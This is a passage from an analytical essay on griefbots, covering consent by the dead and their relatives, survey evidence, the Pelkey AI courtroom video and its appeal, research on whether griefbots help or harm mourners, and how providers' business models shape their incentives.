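Spitale and Germani observe that someone might be happy for their family to read their diary but not for an AI to generate statements from it. They also describe an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents first used it privately, to hear his voice again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly as part of the parents' campaign for gun control. Oliver might well have supported the campaign. But even if he would have wanted his parents to hear his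 voice at home, we could infer little from that about whether he would have wanted the AI to give interviews.

A donor also can't consent for other people. If the daughter's father had approved a griefbot made from all his messages, he would have handed over his son's replies too, although his approval could cover only his own half of the conversation.

### Why a "yes" before death leaves so much open

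Living people can withdraw consent, as when a patient stops a treatment that turns out worse than expected. A griefbot's donor agrees once, usually on the basis of an early version, and can't respond to anything that happens later. Shi and DiFranzo centre their argument on this problem. James Vlahos's father helped make Dadbot, so he clearly approved of it, but Shi and DiFranzo found no public document that set out what he had agreed to, or who could later change the bot, inherit it or delete it.

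Michael Bommer's permission was clearer still, because he supplied the material himself and discussed the project in public. A German newspaper reported that the griefbot would belong to his wife and she could decide whether to delete it. She was not sure she would ever use it, and his consent did not settle whether she should use it or keep it.

People make binding decisions about a future they can't foresee, most obviously in their wills. But an executor's job ends once the property is distributed, whereas a griefbot keeps producing statements that its donor might not have approved. A donor can reduce this problem by restricting the griefbot to her own recordings, so that her consent covers nearly everything it will ever say. She could also forbid certain subjects, set an end date, or name a friend to decide about new models and owners.

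A company can follow a dead person's detailed instructions and still defeat their purpose. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's invented case, Henry paid for twenty years because he wanted to give his children a loving farewell. The company follows his instruction even though the daily conversations wear Rebecca out, and he might have cancelled the contract himself if he could have seen that.

### When the dead left no instructions

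For people who left no word either way, somebody has to choose a default. Lawyers and ethicists mostly discuss three.

The strictest rule is never to make a griefbot without recorded consent. This protects people who would have hated the idea but never thought to say so. It also denies griefbots to mourners whose dead would have agreed if asked. It would have stopped Joshua Barbeau from simulating Jessica, since Shi and DiFranzo found no public evidence that she had authorised it.

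Another possibility is to let the family decide. Relatives usually know the person best, but in the medical studies described earlier they still guessed wrong about a third of the time. With a griefbot, the relative who answers for the dead person is often the one who wants to talk to the bot, which must make an honest answer harder. When relatives disagree, the rule has to specify whether one relative's consent is enough.

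The most permissive default allows griefbots unless the person refused. Edina Harbinja and colleagues proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause that people could put in their wills. This works for people who plan ahead, but silence suggests permission only if people knew they had something to refuse. People who died in 2005 didn't know this, so their silence doesn't suggest permission.

A simple economic model shows what is at stake between requiring recorded consent (opt-in) and requiring a recorded refusal (opt-out). Let *b* be what a person gains or loses from the prospect of their own griefbot, *f* what their relatives gain from it, and *e* the trouble of putting a wish on record. Under opt-in, only people with *b* above *e* bother to say yes. Under opt-out, only people with *b* below −*e* bother to say no. The two rules treat everyone else differently, because those in the middle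 don't care enough to record anything. Opt-out makes them available as griefbots and opt-in doesn't. Per head of population, then:

advantage of opt-in = *e* × (share who would refuse − share who would consent) − (share in the middle) × (average of *b* + *f* among them)

If most people dislike the idea, opt-in saves them the trouble of refusing. But people in the middle barely mind, so their average *b* is close to zero and that part of the sum depends on *f*. If griefbots greatly help relatives, opt-out could be better even in a population where most people would refuse. If they don't help relatives, opt-in is clearly better. The model's result therefore depends on how much griefbots help grieving relatives, which is still unsettled. The model also assumes that a relative's gain can make up for a donor's loss, which anyone who thinks of consent as a right will reject.

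Recording a wish may also be hard. Many people avoid thinking about their own death, and a person can object strongly and still never fill in the form. An opt-out rule would then turn them into a griefbot against their wishes, which is a worse mistake than not simulating someone who was indifferent.

### What people say they want

In August 2023, researchers asked 222 American adults from an online panel to imagine Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would "resurrect" her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures, but they don't know what she would have thought of it. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how socially acceptable it would be for the friends to use the service. The researchers then told each respondent, at random, either that Catherine had agreed to this while she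 was alive or that she had objected.

| Situation | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows what Catherine wanted | 11.3% call it acceptable |
| Nobody knows, but her parents agree | 27% call it acceptable |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% call it acceptable |
| Catherine had objected | 3% call it acceptable |
| Respondents imagine being Catherine | 28% would agree |
| Respondents imagine being her parent | 17% would agree |

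Catherine's own view had by far the largest effect, about two points on the five-point scale. Her parents' agreement helped much less. When respondents put themselves in her place, 59% opposed their own resurrection. The researchers tentatively concluded that opt-in is the better default.

The details of the story probably made people more hostile. "Virtual android" and "resurrect" sound more alarming than a chat window, and the customers were Catherine's friends, not her family. Respondents also answered the same question before and after learning her wishes, which may have hinted that they should change their answer. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded about a third of participants for failing at least one of two comprehension questions. These problems probably don't account for the gap between 58% and 3%, but the 11% and the 28% could easily be higher for a griefbot that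 only a daughter uses.

A much larger Japanese survey, from around 2022, had 2,749 respondents. They imagined that internet companies would release their emails and social media posts to the general public after they died, and ticked every use they would accept from a list of eight. One was an AI system, based on the person's posting history, that would answer other users' questions. Respondents went through the list three times, once assuming that nobody would be paid, once that their heirs would be, and once that they themselves would be while still alive.

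Payment during their lifetime made people only slightly more willing. Fewer than 10% of the whole sample would let other users read their data, and only 4% to 5% would accept the AI system. Willingness was highest among the 417 respondents aged 18 to 29, of whom 19% would allow reading and 11% the AI system if paid while alive. Hardly anyone would allow parodies of their photographs. When asked whether they would make money from a dead person's data if that person had left no clear instructions, 13.9% said yes.

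These answers may be less firm than they seem. People who wanted companies to delete their accounts automatically were about as likely as everyone else to accept some of the uses, although a company can't both delete the data and publish it. The researchers suspected that many respondents couldn't picture what they were being asked about. A public question-answering system also has a different audience from a private griefbot, so consent to one may not cover the other.

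Attitudes may be changing. In Japanese studies from 2021 to 2023, between 1.3% and 6.6% of people were willing to interact with an AI recreation of a dead person. In a February 2025 survey of 1,000 Japanese people, 30% to 40% were receptive to AI images and videos of historical figures, people from the early twentieth century and their own ancestors, though fewer were receptive to chatting with them. Most of these subjects died long ago, which may explain part of the increase.

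In an earlier survey, Japanese students tended to want to keep the accounts of people close to them but have their own erased. If this is common, relatives who decide for the dead will consent more often than the dead would have. Together, the surveys support requiring recorded consent before a griefbot appears in public or makes money. They offer little guidance on the daughter's case, because nobody in either of the main surveys was asked whether their own child could write to a griefbot of them in private.

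### Relatives who disagree and users who never asked

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's principle of mutual consent requires a company to get the explicit agreement of each intended user before introducing them to a griefbot, in addition to the dead person's consent. Simon, Henry's son, never had the chance to refuse, and the reminders he received in his father's voice are an example of what the psychologist Elaine Kasket has called being stalked by the dead. To prevent this, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would keep griefbots on dedicated platforms and bar them from sending notifications outside those platforms or appearing on public social media.

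A request for consent can itself be unwelcome. A message that begins "Your father has left you something", sent three days after the funeral, starts contact before the recipient has agreed to it. A provider could at least write only once, in its own name, and treat silence as a refusal. Consent is harder for children, because somebody else has to agree for them. In another of the invented cases, a dying mother and her husband arrange a griefbot for their eight-year-old son, who is soon confused when it talks of meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would allow only adults to use griefbots, though they admit that nobody yet knows the right age.

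Family pressure can undermine consent even when a company behaves well. Spitale and Germani imagine relatives asking, "Why are you not talking to Dad's bot - don't you miss him?" They also point out that not everyone misses the dead. An abuse survivor might come across a griefbot of their abuser.

Living relatives may object to a griefbot for different reasons. Simon didn't want to hear from the griefbot, and a company can respect that wish without taking anything from Rebecca. The daughter's brother might object that the griefbot contains his own messages, and the company could remove those and leave the rest. But he might also think that their father would have despised the griefbot and that it should not exist, in which case the company can't satisfy both siblings.

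### A right to object without a veto

Shi and DiFranzo developed their idea of "relational authority" for disputes like this one. They argue that authority over a griefbot is spread among the dead person, the people who share its source material, the provider and whoever encounters the result, and that it shifts as the griefbot changes. They therefore reject the idea that authorising a griefbot at the start settles the matter. A private text chat may need permission only from the user and the donor. If the user then posts a video of it, other relatives gain a claim too.

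In practice this gives affected people what Shi and DiFranzo call standing. A person has a plausible claim to notice or review if the griefbot uses their data or likeness, if it draws on records they share, or if they have a family or estate role or encounter it directly. When such a person objects, the provider has to receive the objection, preserve the disputed material, state on what authority the griefbot exists, and explain its decision, but it does not have to do what the objector wants.

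The remedy should fit the complaint. A company might remove a single photograph, pause a cloned voice while it checks who authorised it, or take down a public video and block new uploads of it. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of two people who shared a dog. One builds a chatbot that speaks as the dog, and the other is happy with the memorial photographs but can't bear the chatbot's messages. Deleting everything would hurt the person who built the chatbot, so the company could keep the photographs and review the messages separately.

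Relational authority is a clear improvement on a contact form, which is all that most companies in Shi and DiFranzo's audit offered. It is also better than a veto, which would let any estranged cousin switch off a widow's griefbot. But if the brother is right that their father would have despised the griefbot, and the daughter is right that it comforts her, relational authority gets them a hearing and a reasoned answer without telling the company who should win. The company also has a stake in the decision, because it loses a customer if the brother succeeds. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their controls work.

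A person simulated after death has no one to speak for them unless they appointed someone. Relatives can claim to do so, but each has their own interest. *A Right to Be Left Dead* proposes a right for the dead themselves, modelled on the "right to be let alone" that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890. This would be a considerable change, because American law has generally presumed that privacy ends at death.

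### Strangers who imitate the dead

In March 2024, synthetic videos of several dead Chinese celebrities spread on short-video platforms. One showed the singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. According to Spitale and Germani, his parents complained that it "exposed scars". Later reports said the video was gone, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed it or blocked new uploads of it.

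This was a video, not a chatbot, but it shows how little a label can do. If every copy had been labelled "AI-generated", no viewer would have been fooled, but the parents would have been just as upset. Their permission would not have solved everything either, because Qiao never gave the greeting. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue for keeping griefbots off social media, with an exception for historical public figures. Qiao was a public figure, but a singer whose parents are alive to see the video is hardly a historical one.

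In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Ann, who was not famous and had been murdered eighteen years earlier. It was on Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. Van Kempen and colleagues report that no one had consented to the chatbot and that the company acknowledged a breach of its policies after a public outcry. They add that unauthorised characters often stay on the site because enforcement is slow.

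Someone can make such a chatbot with only a name and a photograph, so rules about access to private messages would not have prevented this one. It probably resembled her very little, but that doesn't make it harmless. On Feinberg's account, the poor likeness might make things worse, because it attached her name to opinions that had nothing to do with her. Her father also had a claim that didn't depend on hers, since he found a chatbot using his daughter's name without having agreed to any of it. Under Shi and DiFranzo's scheme, he would have had standing both as family and as someone exposed to the chatbot. But relatives can use that standing only if they know the chatbot exists.

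### Forgiveness in Christopher Pelkey's name

Strangers made the imitations of Qiao and Crecente. In Arizona, a loving family made one of its own relative, and the result still went wrong. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, ten people spoke in Pelkey's support, and the last item was an AI video of Pelkey, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*. The figure in the video first said it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It then told his killer, "I believe in forgiveness," and a moment later, "I always have and I still do."

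Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script, which reflected her view of him as a forgiving man. The family had therefore clearly consented, and they inferred Pelkey's consent from his character. The judge said that he "loved that AI", Spitale and Germani report, and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter.

Horcasitas appealed. The state and the surviving victims replied that the video clearly credited the sister and was no different from other videos families show at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. It held that the judge had relied on the video and that the video was not reliable (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*).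 It also considered the video's use prejudicial (Krasean and Wong, *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'*, 2026). No Arizona court had ruled on such evidence before.

The video's opening disclosure that it was artificial did not keep the court from voiding the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion on another line of the script, in which the AI Pelkey called the video "a true representation" of who he was, in contrast to how the courtroom had portrayed him. Text messages from Pelkey's phone offered some real evidence of how he expressed himself. Prosecutors had withheld them, and an earlier jury's guilty verdicts against Horcasitas were overturned as a result.

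Wales could have told Horcasitas herself that her brother would have forgiven him, and the judge could have weighed that as a sister's opinion. The video instead presented her opinion as testimony from the victim. Even the word "still" went beyond what she could know, because it implied that a dead man had a present state of mind.

The ruling protects Horcasitas, whose sentence should not depend on an unreliable video. It doesn't decide whether anyone wronged Pelkey. The docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) lists lawyers for the state, the defendant and the surviving victims, but nobody represented Pelkey's own interest in what others said in his name. If he was as forgiving as his sister believed, he might not have objected to the message, but he might still have wanted to decide for himself whether to forgive the man who shot him.

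## Do griefbots help or harm people in grief?

A griefbot could be bad for the people who talk to it even if the dead person would have approved of it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and most made their predictions before there was much evidence.

### The rival predictions

In *Communing with the Dead Online*, Krueger and Osler predict that griefbots will help some mourners. Someone whose partner dies loses the person who would normally have helped her through such a shock. A griefbot could provide some of that help, for instance by calming her or talking her out of self-pity. Even knowing that it is on her phone may steady her during the day. Fabry and Alfano (2024) similarly call griefbots "affective scaffolds", outside supports that people use to manage their feelings. However, according to Medical Xpress' *AI immortality* (2024), Fabry recommends safeguards, including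 software that detects when a user is becoming too dependent and supervision by a grief counsellor.

Krueger and Osler also don't expect most users to get stuck, because a griefbot offers only "thin reciprocity". When a widow tells it about her day, it has no day of its own to describe in return. They think noticing this nudges her to adjust to her husband's absence. If they are right, a griefbot helps partly because it is an imperfect copy, and a better copy might help less.

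Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, expects griefbots to harm many people who would otherwise have grieved successfully. She argues that a mourner's bond with a living person normally turns, over time, into a fairly secure inner sense of that person's presence. With a griefbot, part of the bond stays in software, and she calls this a "pseudo-bond". In an example from Krueger and Osler, Stella talks every night to a griefbot of her grandmother. They consider this a comforting ritual, but Lindemann thinks Stella can't delete the app without fearing that she will lose her grandmother again. Because Stella can get relief whenever grief hurts, she may also put off adjusting to life without her grandmother. Her friends may start to disappoint her because the griefbot is always patient and available.

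Part of the dispute is about what it means to grieve well. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) accepts that griefbots are affective scaffolds but argues for pessimism from the older "Freudian view" that mourners should eventually detach from the dead. By that standard, a griefbot that preserved the bond perfectly would have failed. Data can't settle which standard is right. Lindemann's test is more practical. She counts grief as successful if the mourner can at some point live a fulfilled life again, which researchers can at least ask people about.

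Both sides expect the chats to feel good, so asking whether they do would not help much. Lindemann thinks people will come to depend on griefbots because they ease the pain. The two sides disagree about what happens between chats, over the following months, and when the user stops.

| What researchers could observe | If the griefbot supports a continuing bond | If it holds the user in the loss |
|---|---|---|
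| Acceptance that the person is dead | Grows | Stalls |
| Time spent with other people | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks |
| Two weeks without the griefbot | The user still feels close to the dead person | The user feels that the person has gone again |
| Prolonged grief symptoms, compared with similar mourners who have no griefbot | Fewer | More |

The number of months someone uses a griefbot wouldn't show whether it helps or harms them, because Krueger and Osler allow that it may keep its value for some people in the long term. Tracking mourners day by day would be more informative. *Dynamic networks of prolonged grief symptoms in daily life* (2026) did this, though it didn't study griefbots, and it recommends supporting continuing bonds while discouraging people from avoiding the reality of the loss. A similar study of griefbot users could check whether, in the hours after a chat, they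 do more to continue the bond or to avoid the reality of the loss.

### What users report

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, nine of them men. The interviews averaged 65 minutes. They list only five mourners whose chatbot simulated the dead person. Three of these used Project December, one used Replika and one had programmed his own. Most of the others used Replika as a friend, and one used it as a girlfriend.

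The feedback was overwhelmingly positive. One man who had never been close to his father used Project December to have a conversation they had never managed while his father was alive. He knew it was a simulation and found it "strangely therapeutic". A woman whose father had died two months earlier used hers late at night because she didn't want to keep repeating herself to her family and friends, though she said talking to them was more effective. The researchers had feared that users would withdraw from other people, but many said they still valued their human relationships and that the chatbot complemented them.

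The most dramatic benefit came from a Replika chatbot that played a girlfriend and did not imitate the user's dead wife. The widower, who had been suicidal, said it had saved his life, and he later began going out to restaurants with his parents again. His case suggests that a chatbot can give a mourner company without pretending to be the person who died.

Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of the ten used their chatbots for less than a year, as a transitional stage early on, when grief was most intense. That doesn't describe the five griefbot users very well. Four of them started a year or more after the death, and the man who had programmed a chatbot of his father had been using it for five years.

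These interviews are weak evidence about whether griefbots help. The researchers recruited through social media and online forums, and people who had stopped using a griefbot in distress had less reason to volunteer. The researchers did not measure anyone's grief before and after using the chatbot. They also asked whether the chatbot had said anything that made the person feel better, which encourages people to say yes. Most mourners improve with time, so a person who uses a griefbot for some months will often feel better by the end whether or not it helped.

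Later studies have the same limits. Most of the 26 people Li and Lan interviewed said their griefbots brought emotional relief, but Li and Lan consider the long-term clinical effects unclear. They suspect the effects depend largely on why someone starts using a griefbot, for example to resolve guilt or to create new memories. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes Character.AI users who simulated the dead. One had made a chatbot of a dead dog and found it comforting, but said it also "made me miss her".

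Rebecca Nolan's account best fits Lindemann's prediction. She made a griefbot of her father fifteen years after he died. Before that, she used to talk to him in her head about her life and imagine his replies. She told Beauchemin (2026, *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’*) that it is now as if he "has been removed outside of me" and lives in a computer. She feels she has lost the old relationship and wishes she had never made the griefbot. It also invented a camping trip, which made her angry, so its errors may have contributed to these feelings. Krueger and Osler expect a griefbot's shortcomings to nudge people towards a new kind of bond with the dead, but Nolan already had such a bond and says the griefbot damaged it.

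Surveys of mourners have so far produced little evidence about griefbots. Empathy, a company that sells bereavement support and so has an interest in the results, surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults. Nearly a quarter of those who used AI had used it for help with their bereavement, and 97% of these reported a positive effect. But the question covered practical guidance as well as emotional comfort, and only 23% were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice.

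### No long-term trial

Nobody has published a controlled long-term trial of griefbots. In April 2026, Hatherley and colleagues wrote that researchers lack the evidence to tell whether griefbots help bereaved patients, harm them or make no difference. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review of the wider field, searched seven databases and included only 30 articles, which also covered online support groups, memorials, online therapy and virtual reality.

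The closest thing to a follow-up is a 2023 study by Kawashima and colleagues, described in *Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026). Bereaved people who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had more severe prolonged grief about five months later. Manevich and Haber take this as some support for the worry that griefbots prolong grief. This support is very indirect, because the study measured the wish for a digital bond rather than the use of a griefbot, and people whose grief is worst probably want the dead back most.

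The result is more useful as a warning to researchers about comparing griefbot users with other mourners. If people drawn to griefbots already tend to have worse grief, they will do worse than other mourners even if griefbots are harmless. For a fair test, researchers therefore have to recruit people who all want a griefbot and randomly choose who gets one.

Such a trial is feasible. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of My Grief, an app for bereaved parents that does not imitate anyone, and found that it reduced symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress in the short term. *A 1-year follow-up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* then questioned users after three, six and twelve months. A griefbot trial could follow the same timetable. The comparison group should also spend time reminiscing, for example by rereading the dead person's messages, so that the trial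 can separate the griefbot's effect from that of reminiscing. The trial should also record what happens when people stop using the griefbot, because the two predictions differ most on this point.

### Talking to an empty chair

Supporters of griefbots can point to a therapy that already uses imagined conversations with the dead. In the "empty chair" exercise, a therapist asks the mourner to speak to the dead person as if they were in the room, then to change places and answer for them. Hatherley and colleagues describe a session that the psychologist Robert Neimeyer held with Maria, who was 45 and grieving a terminated pregnancy. Maria told her daughter that she had loved her, even though she had been afraid she would not be what the child needed. Neimeyer suggested that she use the present tense, "I do love you". Maria repeated this, then began to speak about what she herself had needed.

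Hatherley and colleagues cite several studies in which treatments of this kind reduced the symptoms of complicated grief, an older name for much the same condition as prolonged grief disorder. The best known is *Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear and colleagues, 2005), a randomised trial with 95 patients. In the trial, 51% of patients who received a treatment designed for grief responded, compared with 28% of those who received a standard psychotherapy. But besides having an imagined conversation, patients in the grief treatment retold the story of the death and worked on goals for their own lives, so the trial can't show how much the conversation contributed.

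The exercise also differs from a griefbot because the mourner speaks for both people. If the daughter whose father died after their quarrel sat in his chair, she would have to work out for herself what he might say about it, and her therapist could ask why she gave that answer. A griefbot would supply his answer for her. That might help someone who can't imagine any reply, but it might equally remove the part of the exercise that helps. A session also ends after an hour or so, and the therapist is there if it goes badly.

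### Loneliness and dependence

Whether griefbots can relieve mourners' loneliness depends on what kind of loneliness they have. *Emotional vs. social loneliness and prolonged grief* followed 338 widowed Danes aged 65 to 81 for four years after their spouses died. When a person's grief symptoms were worse than usual, their emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment, tended to be worse too. The study found no such link for social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle of people. A companion chatbot may therefore address the wrong kind of loneliness, while a griefbot at least aims at the right one. But earlier grief also predicted later emotional loneliness, so soothing the loneliness might not address its cause.

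Experiments on dependence have used general chatbots rather than griefbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different types of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with others. But the researchers didn't control how much people used it, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

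None of this applies directly to griefbots. ChatGPT's users start with no attachment to it, whereas a widow has loved the person behind the griefbot for decades and could become dependent faster. But some mourners want to say one particular thing and may stop using the griefbot once they have said it. Manevich and Haber mention research that likens the brain mechanisms in prolonged grief disorder to those in addiction. They think it plausible that repeated chats with a griefbot would reinforce these mechanisms, but say that nobody has established this.

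### Who is likely to be at greater risk?

People bereaved by violence, suicide or accidents are much more likely to develop prolonged grief disorder. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites rates of about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural ones. Volunteer samples may have inflated both figures, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Manevich and Haber summarise a large meta-analysis that found other risk factors, including depression, low income, anxious attachment and the loss of a child or partner. The largest contributor was grief that began before the death, as it often does for people caring for someone with dementia.

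These findings show who is likely to have severe grief, but no study has compared the effects of griefbots on different groups, so we don't know whom they would harm. People bereaved suddenly may also have the most to gain. Xygkou and colleagues found that these people, and those who had a difficult relationship with the person who died, were more inclined to want a simulated conversation. Suicide adds a particular danger. A mother may ask her son's griefbot why he killed himself, and if he left no explanation, a language model can easily make one up.

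The argument for caution with recent mourners is sensible but nearly untested. One griefbot user in Xygkou and colleagues' study warned that people in active grief are "not in your right mindset" and might use a chatbot in a way that harms them. Lindemann worries that recent mourners have not yet adjusted to the death and that a griefbot will make it easier to pretend it didn't happen. But the woman who used a griefbot two months after her father's death said it helped. Early harm would be hard to detect, since intense grief is normal at that stage and doctors can't diagnose prolonged grief disorder until at least six months after the death.

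There is even less evidence on children. Manevich and Haber cite a study in which clinicians had significant reservations about giving AI tools to children who were about to lose a parent, and stressed the need for professional oversight. That is informed opinion about a related use, and nobody has measured how griefbots affect bereaved children. The man who had built a griefbot of his father let his daughter talk to it on special days and sometimes had to explain what its answers meant, which is help that a child using an app alone would not have. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* also cites the suicide of a 14-year-old American boy in February 2024 after he had been talking to a chatbot. The case is a serious warning about children and companion chatbots, but it is weak evidence about simulations of the dead because that chatbot played a fictional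 character.

Therapists already avoid using imagined conversations with some patients, including those with severe traumatic stress. Many people bereaved by violence could have such stress, so those with the worst grief may be poor candidates for a griefbot, even in therapy.

### Should griefbots be medical devices?

Lindemann proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices for prolonged grief disorder. Companies would have to show in several phases of testing that their griefbots harm nobody and help people with the disorder. Only people diagnosed with it could use them, under psychological or psychiatric supervision. Their conversations would count as patient data, so griefbots could not use them to recommend products.

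Lindemann bases her suggestion that griefbots might help these patients on a 2020 South Korean television documentary. In it, Jang Ji-sung, whose seven-year-old daughter Na-yeon had died of cancer, met a virtual-reality figure of the girl. Jang seemed to find the encounter both distressing and comforting, and said that she could finally say goodbye. Lindemann acknowledges that it happened once and followed a script, whereas a griefbot can say new things every day.

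The main strength of Lindemann's proposal is that companies would have to produce evidence before selling griefbots to mourners. But it would allow griefbots only for people with prolonged grief disorder, which most mourners never develop, so nearly everyone who now uses one would lose access. This restriction is odd because the disorder's main symptom is often constant longing for the dead, and Lindemann herself worries that griefbots prevent people from accepting a death. She can reply that supervision makes the difference, but that needs testing too. The proposal would also require proof that a griefbot harms nobody, which is more than regulators ask of any drug.

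Enforcement would also be difficult. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explicit services, such as Project December, from covert ones, such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use to imitate the dead although the companies don't advertise them for that. A regulator could plausibly call Project December a medical device, but it would be strange to call Replika one. A mourner who couldn't get a prescription could also describe her father to a general chatbot in a few minutes and ask it to imitate him. Hatherley and colleagues add that where different authorities oversee AI and medical devices, companies could use disputes about who is responsible to delay or escape accountability.

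### A griefbot as part of therapy

Hatherley and colleagues make the more limited proposal that therapists might one day use griefbots with selected patients. They imagine Eric, a man in his twenties whose mother has died of cancer. His use of a griefbot of her counts as therapy only if a therapist recommends it, and Eric then talks to it for a week, keeps a journal of how he feels, and brings the journal to the next session. It doesn't count if he makes the griefbot on his own, even if it helps him, or if he becomes dependent on it and a therapist helps him stop.

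A therapist could introduce a griefbot gradually. The patient might first write a letter to the dead person, then speak to an empty chair as if the person were sitting in it, and then talk to a griefbot, so that each step brings a stronger sense of the person's presence. The therapist could also use a griefbot for a "soft goodbye", in which the patient talks to it early in mourning and then less and less. Building a griefbot could also be a kind of art therapy because, as with a portrait or a scrapbook, the patient has to decide what the person was like and which contradictions to keep. Most current services are badly suited to this because they offer a menu of ready-made personality traits.

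They answer five objections. One is that griefbots interfere with natural grieving. They reply that doctors already give bereaved people antidepressants, so what matters is whether a treatment works. Another is that griefbots deceive people. Besides their comparison with placebos, they argue that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that grieving people are at severe risk of delusion. They cite Xygkou and colleagues, among others, but that study had only ten volunteers, too few to show that delusion is rare.

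Hatherley and colleagues respond to the objection that companies profit from addiction by saying that the same is true of drug companies. Another objection is that a therapeutic griefbot might violate the rights of the dead by deliberately misrepresenting them. For example, a therapist might remove an abusive father's insults so that his son can work towards forgiving him. Hatherley and colleagues compare this to an actor taking liberties with a historical figure. The comparison addresses the father's claims better than the son's needs, because a son who forgives an invented, gentle father may find that he is still angry with the real one.

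The last objection is that therapists don't need griefbots because they can use deepfakes. In one kind of deepfake therapy, software gives the therapist the dead person's face on a video call with the patient, and the therapist chooses every word. Hatherley and colleagues reply that the patient takes no part in building a deepfake, and that a griefbot can draw on the dead person's own writing. Those may be real advantages, but a deepfake gives the therapist far more control, and their main argument for therapeutic griefbots is that a professional can prevent harm. In their example, Eric talks to the griefbot without his therapist for a week. If it told him that his mother was in hell, as a simulation once told Christi Angel about her partner, the therapist wouldn't find out until the next appointment.

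It would be safer to use the griefbot only during therapy sessions. The therapist could also ask the daughter to write down how she thinks her father would reply about the quarrel before she sees the griefbot's version. She would still have to imagine his reply herself, as in the empty-chair exercise, and they could discuss why the two answers differ.

Hatherley and colleagues say that griefbots are not ready for clinical use. There is still room for new treatments, because existing therapy doesn't suit or help everyone. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) describes a review of 169 randomised trials that found individual psychotherapy can improve grief disorder, although many of the studies were at substantial risk of bias. Richard Bryant and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *CBT More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief Symptoms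 Over Time* (2024), say that 15% to 25% of patients decline grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy and 17% to 50% may not respond to it. Some of these patients might accept a griefbot, but their lack of alternatives is not evidence that it would work.

### How far does the comparison with medicines go?

Hatherley and colleagues answer two of the five objections by comparing griefbots to medicines. The comparison shows that an artificial treatment can be acceptable, and that a company's wish to sell more of something is not enough reason to ban it.

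It is doubtful that antidepressants are effective for grief itself, so the example of doctors accepting them because they are effective is less helpful than it looks. In *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear et al., 2016), a randomised trial with 395 patients, adding the antidepressant citalopram to grief therapy eased symptoms of depression but did not significantly improve the patients' grief. A griefbot could similarly make someone less lonely or less sad in the evening and leave the grief as it was, so a trial would have to measure grief as well as loneliness and sadness.

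The addiction comparison also has a weakness. The source that Hatherley and colleagues cite on drug companies' incentives is about the American opioid epidemic, in which millions of people became dependent on drugs even though regulators had approved them and doctors had prescribed them. The epidemic supports their claim that perverse incentives call for regulation, but it also gives reason to doubt that a prescription and a professional are enough to prevent dependence.

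Griefbots are also harder to test and control than medicines. Every tablet of a drug contains the same substance, so doctors can apply the results from one batch to the next. A griefbot gives different answers to different patients, and the company may replace the underlying model a month after the trial ends. Researchers could test a fixed version and require new trials after major changes, but they would still be testing a general method, since each patient's griefbot imitates a different person. A doctor can also limit how many tablets a patient takes home. A therapist who recommends twenty minutes a week with a griefbot needs software that enforces the limit, and even then the patient can paste the same messages into another chatbot.

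## How do providers' interests shape a griefbot, from first use to shutdown?

A therapist who limits a patient to twenty minutes a week with a griefbot also limits the income of any provider that charges by the minute. A provider that charged once, at the start, would lose no income and would save a little on computing. The way a company charges affects which ways of treating mourners cost it money, though it doesn't determine how the company treats them.

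### What each way of charging rewards

| Payment | When the provider earns more | What this can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fee from the user | It sells more griefbots | Big promises before the sale and neglect afterwards, since every later chat costs money to run |
| Subscription | Users take longer to cancel | Keeping users attached, but also keeping the service running and fixing its faults |
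| Minutes or credits | Users talk for longer or more often | Replies that make it hard to say goodbye, particularly on a bad night |
| Advertising | Users spend more time and reveal more about themselves | Frequent contact and questions about users' tastes |
| Payment by the donor in advance | More donors sign up | Promises the company may not survive to keep, and little attention to users, who aren't the customers |

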